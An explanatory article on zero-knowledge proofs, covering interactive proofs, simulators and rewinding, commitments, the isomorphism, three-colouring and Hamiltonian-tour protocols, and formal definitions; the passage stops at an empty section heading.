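# Zero-knowledge proofs and verification without understanding

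## What is an interactive proof, and what would it mean to learn nothing from one?

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a claim is true without giving the verifier anything else it could not have worked out alone. Cryptographers use these proofs when someone must show that a secret meets a condition without revealing it. For example, a user can show a server that she knows her password without sending it. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems take. It uses an unusual notion of proof, in which the two parties talk to each other, the verifier tosses coins, and there is a tiny chance that the verifier accepts a false claim.

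*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced both interactive proofs, in which a prover and verifier converse, and the question of how much knowledge a proof gives away. According to *How Zero-Knowledge Proofs Were Invented*, an interview with Shafi Goldwasser published by the venture-capital firm a16z crypto, the work began with the question of how to play poker securely over the telephone, and the paper was rejected repeatedly before it was published. László Babai independently devised a close relative, the Arthur-Merlin game, in which the prover sees every coin the verifier tosses. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) is the fuller journal version of the 1985 paper.

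### The ordinary proof and its witness

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. A Hamiltonian tour follows the edges, visits every vertex exactly once and returns to where it started. Some graphs have such a tour and some don't, and nobody knows a fast general way to tell which. Checking a proposed tour is easy, though. If the tour is given as an ordered list of a graph's 1,000 vertices, the checker only has to confirm that no vertex appears twice and that an edge joins each vertex to the next, and the last to the first.

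The list is a witness, a piece of data that makes the truth of a claim quick to check. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, require that a witness be short and that a false claim have none, but it doesn't matter how long the witness took to find. A check is quick if it is efficient in the complexity theorists' sense, which means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length $n$ of the input, such as $n^3$. For an input of length 100, $n^3$ is a million steps, while searching all $2^{100}$ strings of that length would take more than $10^{30}$. Efficient computations may toss coins, but NP is the class of claims whose witnesses can be checked efficiently without them.

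Goldwasser and colleagues started by observing that a witness usually reveals more than the fact it proves. Whether a graph has a Hamiltonian tour is a single bit of information, but a verifier who is shown the tour also learns the tour itself. Similarly, the obvious way to show that some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true is to exhibit such a choice. Goldreich (1987) explained in *Randomness, Interactive Proofs and Zero-Knowledge* that this extra information is useful because, unless every problem in NP is easy, someone who already believes that a satisfying choice exists may still find it hard to produce one.

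### Proof as a conversation

Someone who writes down a proof has to answer every possible question in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues contrasted proofs that can be written in a book with proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where a listener can ask about a doubtful step. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask questions too. The prover and verifier both know the claim and exchange messages about it. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier must compute efficiently, may toss coins that the prover doesn't see, and accepts or rejects at the end.

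Such an exchange must meet two conditions to count as a proof. Completeness means that if the claim is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts with probability 1 or very nearly 1. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with only a tiny probability, whatever the prover does. In the 1989 version, Goldwasser and colleagues required that for claims of length $n$, the probability of each kind of error be below $1/n^k$ for every $k$, once $n$ is large enough; repeating the exchange then pushes the error below $2^{-n}$. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives a simpler form that is now common. The verifier accepts every true claim with probability exactly 1 and a false one with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the level of security and a value of 100 makes the error negligible in practice.

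Soundness protects a verifier that knows nothing about the prover's program. The verifier has to trust only that its own coin flips are random. If soundness holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power, cryptographers call the system an argument instead of a proof.

Interaction makes new claims provable only if the verifier tosses coins. Without coins, the prover could work out every question beforehand and write down the entire exchange, which would then serve as an ordinary witness. Goldreich and colleagues accordingly note that interactive proofs with a coinless verifier cover exactly the class NP. Zero-knowledge proofs also need some chance of accepting a false claim, because one that never did so could exist only for claims that the verifier could have settled efficiently without any prover.

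A purist can object that a procedure which sometimes errs is not a proof. Goldreich largely concedes that the word may not fit, but answers that any reasonable person who trusts their own coin tosses will believe the result anyway. This seems right as a point about belief, to the extent that the tosses are unpredictable. A prover who can foresee them can pass the test with a false claim, no matter how many rounds there are.

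### The colour-blind verifier

The usual teaching example needs no mathematics. The verifier is red-green colour-blind and has two balls that look alike to him. The prover says that one is red and the other green. In Columbia University's version, the verifier shows her one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and randomly either swaps the balls or keeps them in place. He then shows her the balls again, and she has to say whether he swapped them.

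If the balls differ in colour, she gets it right every time, so the test is complete. If they have the same colour, she can't see what he did behind his back, so she is right with probability 1/2. A cheat passes $k$ rounds with probability $1/2^k$, which is 1/4 for two rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 for 20. The verifier ends up practically certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

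Whether the verifier learns anything can depend on exactly what he asks. Chan (2017), in *Advanced topic*, compares two tests in which a colour-blind verifier repeatedly draws one of two balls. If the prover names the colour each time, he learns the colours of the balls, which he could not have found out alone. If she says only whether it is the same ball as last time, he learns nothing new, because he drew the balls himself and, as long as he keeps track of them, already knows the right answer.

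### What it means to have learned nothing

The definition of zero knowledge generalises that last observation. A verifier has learned nothing from a conversation if it could by itself have produced everything it saw. Formally, there must be an efficient program that imitates the conversation without the prover's help. In the swapping game, the program tosses a coin 20 times, writes "swapped" or "not swapped" according to each toss, and writes the same word again as the prover's reply. Each possible record is then as likely as it would be in a real session with an honest prover.

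Goldwasser and colleagues illustrated this with a reporter who wonders whether to call a police officer about a crime. If he can generate at his typewriter the same conversations he would have had with her, with the same probabilities, he doesn't need to call.

But the verifier in the swapping game is supposed to come away convinced, even though he could have forged the record of the conversation himself. Goldreich points out that the verifier is convinced because the conversation happened live, not because of its text. He chose in secret whether to swap the balls, and the prover had to answer from their look alone. A forger, by contrast, can write the question and the answer together and throw away any part that doesn't fit.

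Knowledge, in this sense, is therefore quite different from information. Suppose the prover sends the verifier the results of a million random coin tosses. Claude Shannon's theory of information measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes, so this message carries a million bits, since the verifier could not have predicted any of the tosses. But it carries no knowledge, because the verifier can toss a million coins itself and get results that serve equally well, as nothing about the claim depends on which ones came up. Now suppose the prover instead sends the prime factors of a 600-digit number that both parties already have. The number determines its factors, so in Shannon's sense the message removes no uncertainty. Yet nobody knows an efficient general method of factoring such numbers, so the verifier may have received something it could never have computed. For Goldwasser and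 colleagues, who went on to measure knowledge in bits, a message conveys knowledge when it transmits the output of a computation that the recipient cannot carry out.

All of this assumed that the verifier follows the rules. In Chan's same-or-different test, a verifier who secretly introduces a third ball of his own will learn whether its colour matches the previous one, which he could not have found out himself. A protocol that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss has the same flaw, and it works like the ball test but with numbers.

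A number $y$ is a quadratic residue modulo $x$ if some whole number's square leaves the same remainder as $y$ on division by $x$, and a nonresidue otherwise. Only numbers that share no factor with $x$ count. Modulo 15, for example, the residues are 1 and 4, and 2 is a nonresidue. For a large $x$ with unknown prime factors, nobody knows an efficient way to tell residues from nonresidues in the hard cases. To test the claim that $y$ is a nonresidue, the verifier picks a random $z$, tosses a coin, and sends the remainder of either $z^2$ or $y z^2$. With $x = 15$, $y = 2$ and $z = 7$, the verifier sends either 4 or 8. The prover must then say which of the two options the verifier chose. If $y$ is a nonresidue, $z^2$ is a residue and $y z^2$ is not, so a powerful prover can always tell. If $y$ is a residue, both options give a random residue and the prover can only guess.

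An honest verifier already knows each answer. A dishonest one can send 42 without squaring anything, and the prover's reply reveals whether 42 is a residue modulo $x$. Since the verifier may have no efficient way to compute that, the protocol may not be zero-knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore required that an imitation exist for every efficient verifier, including those that break the rules, and designed a different protocol for nonresidues that meets this requirement. Its main idea, which Goldreich and colleagues later used for graphs, is that the verifier must show it built its question properly before the prover answers.

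### Locked boxes

In many zero-knowledge proofs, the prover also has to settle on an answer before hearing the question, without letting the verifier see it too early. A locked box meets both requirements. The prover writes the answer on a slip of paper, locks it in the box, gives the box to the verifier and keeps the key. The prover then can't change the answer, and the verifier can't read it until the prover hands over the key.

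The digital equivalent of the box is a commitment. MIT's *Lecture 11* lists the two properties it needs: hiding, which keeps the receiver from reading the content, and binding, which keeps the sender from opening the same commitment in two different ways. One way to commit to a bit is to encrypt it together with a random string $r$ and send the result. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the bit and $r$, and the receiver repeats the encryption and compares. If no encryption of 0 is also an encryption of 1, the sender cannot open the commitment as the other bit.

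Because no encryption of 0 is also an encryption of 1, a receiver with unlimited time could try every possible $r$ until one fits, and so learn the bit. The encryption hides the bit only from receivers who must compute efficiently. To explain this, we need to say in what sense the encryptions of 0 and of 1 are alike, even though the two sets don't overlap.

### Three degrees of likeness

Goldwasser and colleagues approach the question by imagining a judge who receives sample strings from one of two random processes, $U$ or $V$, and must say which process produced them. They measure how alike the processes are by what the judge would need in order to do better than chance.

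If $U$ and $V$ are identical, meaning that every string has the same probability under both, no judge can tell them apart, even with unlimited samples and time. The swapping game meets this standard.

They are statistically close if the total difference between their probabilities,

$$\sum_{\alpha} \bigl|\Pr[U=\alpha]-\Pr[V=\alpha]\bigr|,$$

is negligible, which means that as the input grows the sum shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the input's length. For an example, let $U$ pick a string of 100 bits with equal probability for each. Let $V$ do the same, except that it never produces the string of 100 zeros and produces the string of 100 ones twice as often. The total difference is $2 \cdot 2^{-100}$. Unlimited thinking time is no use to a judge who sees only a feasible number of samples, because the two odd strings will almost certainly never turn up.

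Computational indistinguishability is the weakest of the three. The judge must also work efficiently, and every efficient test must give the verdict "$U$" with almost the same probability on samples from either process. Encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1 meet this condition if the encryption is secure. In the committing scheme above, the two sets of encryptions never overlap, so the sum has its maximum value, 2, and a judge with enough time would be right on every sample, but no efficient judge does noticeably better than guessing at random. Goldreich holds that one should treat such distributions as equal for all practical purposes, which is fair if the encryption is as hard to break as cryptographers assume.

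Cryptographers grade zero knowledge on the same scale, as perfect, statistical or computational, according to how closely the imitated conversation matches the real one. In *Lecture 12*, Block (2026) combines these three grades with other choices, such as whether the verifier may cheat, to get roughly 24 notions. According to Block, people who say just "zero-knowledge proof" usually mean a system with at least the computational grade and with secrecy against a verifier who follows the rules. This is much weaker than the 1989 definition, and it would not rule out the trick with 42.

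## How can a prover show that a solution exists without showing the solution?

Suppose the prover knows a solution that is hard to find, such as a Hamiltonian tour, and wants the verifier to learn only that one exists. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1987) described a general recipe: break the solution into pieces. The verifier must be able to tell whether any single piece is properly made, and if every piece is, the solution must be correct. But one piece alone must give no hint of the rest. The prover hides all the pieces, the verifier picks one, and the prover reveals it. If there is no solution, at least one piece is faulty, and the verifier has some chance of picking it. They then repeat the procedure with the solution broken up in a new way, so that pieces from different rounds don't fit together.

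### Two paths, one shape

The simplest case, graph isomorphism, needs no locked boxes. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. Let $G_0$ be the path 1-2-3-4, which has edges between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Let $G_1$ be the path 2-4-1-3. The renaming $\varphi$ that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3 turns $G_0$ into $G_1$. This renaming is the witness. Anyone can find it in graphs this small, but suppose that only the prover knows it.

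In the protocol that Goldreich and colleagues devised, each round has three messages.

1. The prover picks one of the 24 possible renamings at random, applies it to $G_1$ and sends the resulting graph $H$. Say the renaming $\pi$ sends 1 to 4, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2. Then $H$ is the path 3-2-4-1.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a renaming that turns either $G_0$ or $G_1$ into $H$.
3. If the verifier asked about $G_1$, the prover sends $\pi$. If it asked about $G_0$, the prover applies first $\varphi$ and then $\pi$, and sends the combined renaming, which takes 1 to 3, leaves 2 alone, and takes 3 to 4 and 4 to 1.

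The verifier applies the renaming to the graph it asked about and checks that $H$ comes out. Both answers above pass.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, $H$ cannot be isomorphic to both of them, because then $G_0$ and $G_1$ would be isomorphic to each other. So at least one of the two requests has no correct answer, and the verifier makes that request with probability 1/2. Suppose $G_1$ were a star, with vertex 1 joined to each of the other three. A cheating prover could send a copy of either the path or the star and hope that the verifier asks about the graph it copied. If it sends a triangle with an isolated vertex instead, it fails whichever graph the verifier asks about, so the chance of catching a cheat is at least one half. As in the swapping game, each further round at least halves a cheat's chance of going undetected.

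The verifier sees one renaming per round, and it is always random. The prover chooses $\pi$ at random, and $\varphi$ followed by $\pi$ is just as random because each of the 24 possible results comes from exactly one choice of $\pi$. Only someone who had both answers for the same $H$ could work out $\varphi$. In the example, the combined renaming sends 1 to 3 and $\pi$ sends 2 to 3, so $\varphi$ must send 1 to 2. The prover therefore has to create a new $H$ in every round.

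### Guess, and rewind if wrong

This is a good reason to expect secrecy, but it isn't a proof. Instead of tossing a coin, a dishonest verifier could look at $H$ first and, for example, ask about $G_0$ exactly when vertex 1 is at an end of the path. Goldreich and colleagues warn that intuition is unreliable here, because one would have to foresee every efficient way a verifier could break the rules.

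Their proof works for all such verifiers at once. Cryptographers call the program that imitates the conversation a simulator. It imitates the verifier's view, which consists of the verifier's input, its coin tosses and the messages it receives. The simulator doesn't know $\varphi$, but it can run the verifier's program and feed it messages. It starts by guessing which graph the verifier will ask about. It then applies a random renaming to that graph and gives the result to the verifier's program as $H$. If the program asks about the guessed graph, the simulator already has the right answer and adds the exchange to its record. Otherwise, the simulator returns the program to its state before it received $H$, with the same coin tosses, and tries again with a new guess and a new renaming. This is called rewinding.

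Four vertices can be ordered in 24 ways, and each path can be read from either end, so there are 12 different paths. A random renaming of $G_0$ produces each path with probability 1/12, and so does a random renaming of $G_1$, so $H$ is independent of the simulator's guess. Whatever rule the verifier's program uses, its request matches the guess with probability exactly 1/2. The simulator rewinds after each mismatch, so it needs two tries per round on average.

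Throwing away the failed tries doesn't distort the record, as we can check in this example by counting. There are 48 equally likely combinations of a guess and a renaming. Each of the 12 paths comes from four of them, two starting from $G_0$ and two from $G_1$. For any given path, the verifier's rule selects one of the two graphs, so exactly two of the four combinations survive. That leaves 24 possible records, all equally likely. A real session with the prover gives the same 24 records, one for each choice of $\pi$, with the same probabilities. So the protocol is perfect zero-knowledge, the strongest of the three grades.

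A cheating prover can't use the same trick, because it has no way to rewind a live verifier.

The method works because the rounds come one after another. If the prover sent the graphs for all $k$ rounds at once, the simulator would have to guess all $k$ requests together, which takes $2^k$ tries on average (Haber 1987, *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols*).

Rewinding also assumes that the simulator can return the verifier to its exact earlier state. This is easy with an ordinary program but not obviously possible with a quantum computer. Vidick and Watrous (2016) explain in *Quantum Proofs* that a quantum verifier may begin with a quantum state that is useful for its attack, and that a failed guess may damage this state beyond repair. For some time, nobody knew whether even the isomorphism protocol was zero-knowledge against such a verifier. The quantum rewinding lemma solves this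 problem when the guess succeeds with the same probability whatever state the verifier holds. Learning that the guess failed then reveals nothing about the state, so the simulator can recover the state and try again. The lemma covers the isomorphism protocol because the probability there is always 1/2.

The protocol is no longer a good way to protect real secrets, because a much faster way to find isomorphisms is now known. When Goldreich and colleagues published the protocol, the fastest known method took time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of vertices, $n$. In 2015, László Babai announced an algorithm that takes about $2^{(\log n)^c}$ steps for some constant $c$, which grows only a little faster than a fixed power of $n$. Haber had already pointed out that an efficient algorithm would make the result trivial, since a verifier could then settle the question without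 a prover. Babai's algorithm isn't quite efficient in the strict sense, so the theorem still has some content.

### Three colours in locked boxes

A graph is three-colourable if three colours are enough to colour its vertices so that every edge joins vertices of different colours. Nobody knows an efficient method for deciding whether a large graph is three-colourable, and there are good reasons to doubt that one exists. The protocol of Goldreich and colleagues lets a prover who knows such a colouring prove that it exists.

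In each round, the prover shuffles the colours at random. For example, red might become blue, blue become green and green become red. There are six possible shuffles, including the one that changes nothing. The prover then puts the new colour of each vertex in its own locked box, labels the box with the vertex's number, and gives all the boxes to the verifier. The verifier picks an edge at random. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge, and the verifier checks that they contain two different colours. In the digital version, the boxes are commitments.

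The prover shuffles the colours each round so that the verifier can't copy down the whole colouring by opening a different edge each time. The verifier sees only two different colours in random order, and earlier rounds don't help because the names of the colours have changed.

If the graph has no proper colouring, then however the prover fills the boxes, at least one edge has the same colour at both ends or something that isn't a colour at all. Because the boxes are binding, the prover can't repair that edge after hearing the verifier's choice. With $E$ edges, the verifier catches the cheat with probability at least $1/E$ per round. That's not much, so the test needs many rounds. For a graph with 100 edges and 2,000 rounds, the chance that a cheat survives is at most

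$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{2000}\approx 1.9\times 10^{-9},$$

or about 2 in a billion. Goldreich and colleagues use $E^2$ rounds, which brings the chance below $e^{-E}$.

### A simulator that knows no colouring

The simulator works as before, except that it now guesses an edge. It puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that edge and a 0, which isn't a colour, in every other box. If the verifier's program picks the guessed edge, the simulator opens the two boxes and keeps the exchange. Otherwise it rewinds. The guess is right about once in $E$ tries, so a graph with 100 edges takes about 100 tries per round. The simulator in MIT's lecture stops after $E^2$ failures, which rarely happens because the chance is about $e^{-E}$.

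Whatever the verifier gains from a session, it could also gain by running the simulator, but that might take about $E$ times as long, where $E$ is the number of tries the simulator needs. So the session might at least save the verifier some time. For the isomorphism protocol, the factor is only 2. Goldreich and colleagues consider this slowdown the most important measure of a protocol's efficiency and would like it to be a constant.

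This time, though, the imitation is imperfect. The two open boxes look exactly as they would in a real session, but the closed ones contain zeros instead of a colouring. Anyone who could see into the closed boxes would notice the difference, so the claim of zero knowledge depends on how well the commitments hide their contents.

Goldreich and colleagues show that any efficient test that distinguishes simulated sessions from real ones would also break the encryption. Suppose there are 60 closed boxes, and some test gives the verdict "real" 6 percentage points more often for real sessions than for simulated ones. If we replace the real contents with zeros, one box at a time, the rate of "real" verdicts falls by 6 points over 60 steps, so at least one step must lower it by a tenth of a point or more. That step changes only one encryption, from a colour to a 0, so the test could be used to distinguish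 an encrypted colour from an encrypted 0, which secure encryption is supposed to make impossible. The same reasoning applies to a verifier who tries to choose its edge according to what is in the boxes.

The argument builds a test against the encryption, and this test has the prover's colouring written into it. There may be no efficient way to find that colouring, so the argument works only if the encryption is secure even against attackers who start with helpful advice they couldn't have computed. Goldreich and colleagues did not know whether ordinary security would be enough.

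The colouring protocol is only computationally zero-knowledge. A verifier who stores the commitments and breaks the encryption twenty years later can read the entire colouring, but extra computing power does not help a prover cheat.

### From colourings to theorems

The method for hiding colourings works for every claim in NP because three-colouring is NP-complete. This means that one can efficiently translate any such claim into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the claim is true. To prove the claim, the prover shows that the graph has a three-colouring without revealing it.

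A prover might claim that a theorem has a formal proof of at most $n$ lines, each of bounded length. Every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the whole proof in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. The proof is therefore a witness, and the claim is in NP.

The translation has two stages. The first turns the checking program into a logical formula, with one variable for each bit of the unknown proof and for each intermediate result of the check. The formula's short clauses together require each step of the computation to follow correctly from the one before and the program to accept at the end. Some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause if and only if a proof of the permitted length exists.

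The second stage turns the formula into a graph. It begins with a triangle, whose three vertices must have different colours, called "true", "false" and "neutral". Each variable gets one vertex for itself and one for its negation. Edges join these two to each other and to the neutral corner, so one must be "true" and the other "false". Each clause gets a few more vertices, arranged so that three colours are enough only if at least one of the clause's terms is "true". A three-colouring of the finished graph therefore gives values for the variables that satisfy the formula.

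The verifier can build this graph from the theorem and the number $n$ alone, so it doesn't have to trust the prover's translation. The prover can turn its proof into a colouring just as mechanically. As Haber notes, the standard translations also convert a witness for the original statement into a witness for the new one, so a prover who has the proof needs no more computing power than the verifier. Goldreich and colleagues also had to make sure that knowing the original theorem wouldn't help a verifier extract information from the graph. It doesn't, because the translation can be reversed efficiently, so anyone with the graph could recover the theorem anyway.

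Blum presented this result to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1986. His example of a theorem that someone might want to prove this way was Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had yet proved. The verifier would learn that a proof exists within an announced length limit, and that the prover almost certainly has one, but would learn nothing about how the proof works. The limit is public, but a prover who doesn't want to reveal that the proof takes 300 lines can announce a limit of 1,000, which requires a larger graph.

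The protocol convinces the verifier only that a proof of at most $n$ lines exists in a particular formal system, so the verifier should believe the theorem only as far as it trusts the axioms. If a theorem is true but its shortest proof is longer than $n$ lines, the prover's claim is false and the prover will almost certainly fail.

Cryptographers have used zero-knowledge proofs mostly to show that a computation on secret data was done correctly, rather than to prove mathematical theorems. Many steps in a cryptographic protocol require a party to compute a message from earlier messages and its own secrets. The statement that some secret value makes this message correct is in NP, so the party can attach a zero-knowledge proof of it. Haber describes adding such a proof to every message in a protocol, so that anyone who breaks the rules is almost certain to get caught while everyone's secrets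 stay hidden. In another example, from MIT's lecture, a party can prove that $y$ is the result of running a public program on some data while showing only an encryption of the data.

### Blum's two-way choice

Proving a theorem by way of graph colouring is slow in practice. Keeping a cheating prover's chance of success to 2 in a billion takes about 20 rounds per edge, and an interesting theorem could easily produce a graph with a million edges. The proof would then take 20 million rounds, and the prover would have to make a new commitment for every vertex in each round.

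Blum found a protocol for proving that a graph has a Hamiltonian tour, in which the number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the graph. The prover puts the names of the $n$ vertices into $n$ boxes in random order. For every pair of boxes, it prepares another box, with a 1 inside if an edge joins the two vertices and a 0 if not. It locks all the boxes and gives them to the verifier, who makes one of two requests.

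The verifier can ask to see either the graph or the tour. If it asks for the graph, the prover opens all the boxes, and the verifier checks that they describe the right graph. If it asks for the tour, the prover opens only the $n$ pair boxes along the tour, and the verifier checks that each contains a 1 and that together they form a single closed loop through all $n$ positions. The boxes with the names stay locked. If the graph has no tour, the boxes may describe the right graph or contain a tour, but not both, so the verifier catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/2.

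After 29 rounds, a cheat's chance of escaping detection is $1/2^{29}$, again about 2 in a billion. The colouring protocol needed 2,000 rounds to reach that level for a graph with only 100 edges. But each round here needs more boxes. A graph with 1,000 vertices takes 1,000 boxes for the names and 499,500 for the pairs.

Neither request helps the verifier. The first gives it a randomly shuffled copy of a graph it already had. The second gives it a loop through $n$ anonymous boxes, and every such loop is equally likely because the prover always uses the same tour and reshuffles the vertices each round. The simulator tosses a coin and fills the boxes either with a shuffled copy of the graph or with a random loop and zeros everywhere else. If the verifier's program makes the request that the simulator didn't prepare for, the simulator rewinds the program and tries again. This takes about two tries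 per round, as with isomorphism. As with colouring, anyone who can break the encryption can look inside the closed boxes and detect the imitation. Haber spells out the digital version and notes that its imitation is computationally, but not statistically, indistinguishable from a real session.

The approach also works for problems other than tours. Blum gives a protocol for three-colouring in which the verifier can make either of two requests. It can ask to see the graph without its colours, or the colours without the vertices' names, in which case it checks that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The Hamiltonian tour problem is also NP-complete, so a prover could use it instead of colouring to prove theorems. A protocol can also work directly with the circuit that checks the witness, without using graphs, as the most efficient proposals of the time did, according to Goldreich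 and colleagues.

### Everything that has an interactive proof

All of this works for claims with short witnesses, but interactive proofs cover more claims than these. For example, they can prove that a logical formula has exactly $2^{100}-13$ satisfying choices, even though listing them all would take far too long and nobody knows a shorter witness. MIT's lecture states the general result, due to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir, that a claim has an interactive proof exactly when it belongs to PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory below a fixed power of the input's length, no matter how long it takes. It includes questions about which player can force a win in many board games of limited length.

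Every one of these claims also has a zero-knowledge proof if secure commitments exist. Goldreich and colleagues credit Russell Impagliazzo and Moti Yung with proving this first, but the two published only the result, without the proof. Michael Ben-Or and colleagues later published a different proof in full.

The construction reuses the result for NP. It starts from an interactive proof in which the verifier sends only its coin tosses, as in Babai's Arthur-Merlin games. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser had shown how to convert any interactive proof into this form with only two extra messages. The prover follows this proof but sends a commitment to each answer instead of the answer itself. It must then show that the committed answers, together with the verifier's coin tosses, would have made the verifier accept. This claim is in NP, because the information that opens the commitments is a short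 witness for it, so the prover can prove it in zero knowledge without opening them.

This result can't be extended further, because every zero-knowledge proof is itself an interactive proof. It also relies on about the weakest assumption one could hope for, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to undo on typical inputs, and they are enough to build secure commitments. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle whether some problems in NP are hard, but nearly all of modern cryptography already depends on them.

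The prover, however, may need much more computing power than before. For a claim in NP, the prover can be an ordinary computer that has the witness. For a claim about the exact number of satisfying choices, it has to answer questions that no known efficient program can answer, and hiding the answers in boxes doesn't reduce the computation needed to find them.

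## What exactly does zero knowledge guarantee?

The isomorphism and colouring protocols each came with a simulator. The general definition requires one for every possible verifier. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, there is an efficient simulator whose output, on every true claim, no judge can tell from that verifier's view. In symbols,

$$\forall V^*\ \exists S\ \forall x\in L:\quad S(x)\approx \mathrm{View}_{V^*}(x).$$

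Here $L$ is the set of true claims of some kind, such as the pairs of isomorphic graphs. $V^*$ and $S$ are efficient programs, $\mathrm{View}_{V^*}(x)$ is what $V^*$ sees when it interacts with the honest prover about $x$, and $\approx$ stands for one of the three degrees of likeness.

### Reading the definition

The formula refers to $V^*$, which can be any efficient program, rather than to the verifier that the protocol prescribes. Zero knowledge is therefore a property of the prover alone, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, just as soundness is a property of the verifier alone.

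The view must include the verifier's coin tosses. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol in which the verifier picks a random number, squares it, and sends the remainder after dividing by a public number $n$. The prover returns a random number whose square leaves the same remainder. Suppose $n=15$ and the verifier picks 2 and sends 4. The possible replies are 2, 7, 8 and 13. If the prover sends 7, an eavesdropper who sees only 4 and 7 learns nothing, because anyone can pick 7 and square it. But the verifier knows it picked 2, so it can compute $7-2=5$ and $7+2=9$, which share the factors 5 and 3, respectively, with 15. A reply of 8 works equally well, so half of the possible replies reveal the factors of $n$.

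The order of the quantifiers matters. If the formula began "for every $V^*$ and every $x$ there is an $S$", the simulator could depend on the claim. Each graph with a Hamiltonian tour would then have a simulator with that tour written into its code, and a prover who just sent the tour would count as zero-knowledge. The real definition rules this out because it fixes the simulator before the claim, and no program can store the tours of infinitely many graphs.

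The simulator also has to depend on the verifier $V^*$, and it usually does so by running $V^*$'s program. In the isomorphism protocol, one verifier may always ask about $G_0$ and another always about $G_1$. Their views differ, so a single simulator with no access to the verifier could not match both.

Goldwasser and colleagues define "efficient" slightly more loosely for the simulator than for the verifier, limiting only the simulator's average running time. In their example, the verifier sends a random string and, if the string has some rare property, the prover replies with another random string that has it. If a fraction $p$ of all strings have the property, the simulator needs about $1/p$ tries to find one. But it has to search only with probability $p$, so the average number of tries is 1, even if nobody knows $p$. For perfect zero knowledge, *Super-Perfect Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by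 Goldreich and Teichner, describes the standard definition differently, as one in which the simulator has a firm time limit but may fail with probability up to one half. They call a protocol super-perfect if its simulator never fails, and they show how to modify the isomorphism protocol to make it super-perfect.

The formula covers only true claims. An honest prover never tries to prove a false one, so there is no real session to imitate. Given a false claim, the simulator may produce nonsense or a record in which the verifier accepts. For claims that are hard to decide, it must produce an accepting record at least sometimes. Otherwise anyone could settle a claim by running the simulator and checking whether the verifier accepted. The colouring simulator, for example, produces accepting records for graphs that have no three-colouring, since it never uses a colouring. This doesn't endanger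 soundness as long as the simulator can do something a live prover can't, such as rewinding.

Goldwasser and colleagues were mainly interested in larger cryptographic protocols. Suppose a protocol would be secure if, at some point, an angel truthfully told one party whether the other's claim was correct. They wanted a definition under which a zero-knowledge proof could replace the angel. They could prove that this substitution worked in particular cases but had no general theorem.

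### Which verifiers, and how good an imitation?

A weaker notion, honest-verifier zero knowledge, requires a simulator only for the verifier that follows the rules. The colouring protocol would still meet this definition if the prover revealed the whole colouring to any verifier that sent an extra message asking for it, because a verifier that follows the rules never sends that message.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives a more natural example, the graph version of the trick with 42. To show that two graphs are not isomorphic, the prover has to say which of them the verifier secretly picked and shuffled. A dishonest verifier can instead send a third graph found elsewhere, and may learn from the reply which of the two graphs it copies.

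The other choice is whether $\approx$ means perfect, statistical or computational likeness. Even in perfect and statistical zero knowledge, $V^*$ must be efficient; only the judge who compares the records afterwards has unlimited time. Goldwasser and colleagues made computational likeness the default and thought it entirely adequate for real use. Their judges are circuits, which may have helpful facts about $x$ built in. Some claims in NP, including three-colourability, probably can't be proved in perfect or statistical zero knowledge.

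### What the verifier already knows

A verifier usually has some information before a session begins, such as a colouring of the graphs whose isomorphism is in question, or notes from earlier sessions. The simple formula above doesn't account for this information, so a protocol can satisfy the formula and still fail to be zero-knowledge when someone runs it twice.

An artificial example shows how a protocol can be zero-knowledge in one session but leak the witness over two. Suppose the members of some collection of strings look random, but no efficient program can produce one by itself. The prover has unlimited computing power and can recognise members. We add a step to a zero-knowledge protocol. The verifier sends a string, and the prover reveals the witness if the string is in the collection, or sends back a random member if it isn't. This is harmless in a single session, because the verifier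 can't produce a member and so only receives one, which the simulator can replace with an ordinary random string. But in a second session the verifier can send the member it received in the first, and the prover then reveals the witness.

The remedy is to give the verifier an extra input $H$, called auxiliary input, which can be any string of polynomial length. The simulator receives the same $H$:

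$$\forall V^*\ \exists S\ \forall x\in L\ \forall H:\quad S(x,H)\approx \mathrm{View}_{V^*}(x,H).$$

The artificial protocol now fails the test because $H$ could be in the collection, and the simulator would then have to produce the witness.

A proof that is zero knowledge with auxiliary input stays zero knowledge when repeated in sequence. To imitate two sessions, we run the simulator for the first and pass its output to the simulator for the second as $H$. The same works for any polynomial number of sessions, because the sum of the small errors is still negligible. Goldwasser and colleagues report that they could prove this with the auxiliary input but not without it. The definition allows $H$ to be any string, including one that no efficient program could have computed, because the verifier may have interacted with a more powerful machine before.

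### Rewinding and its limits

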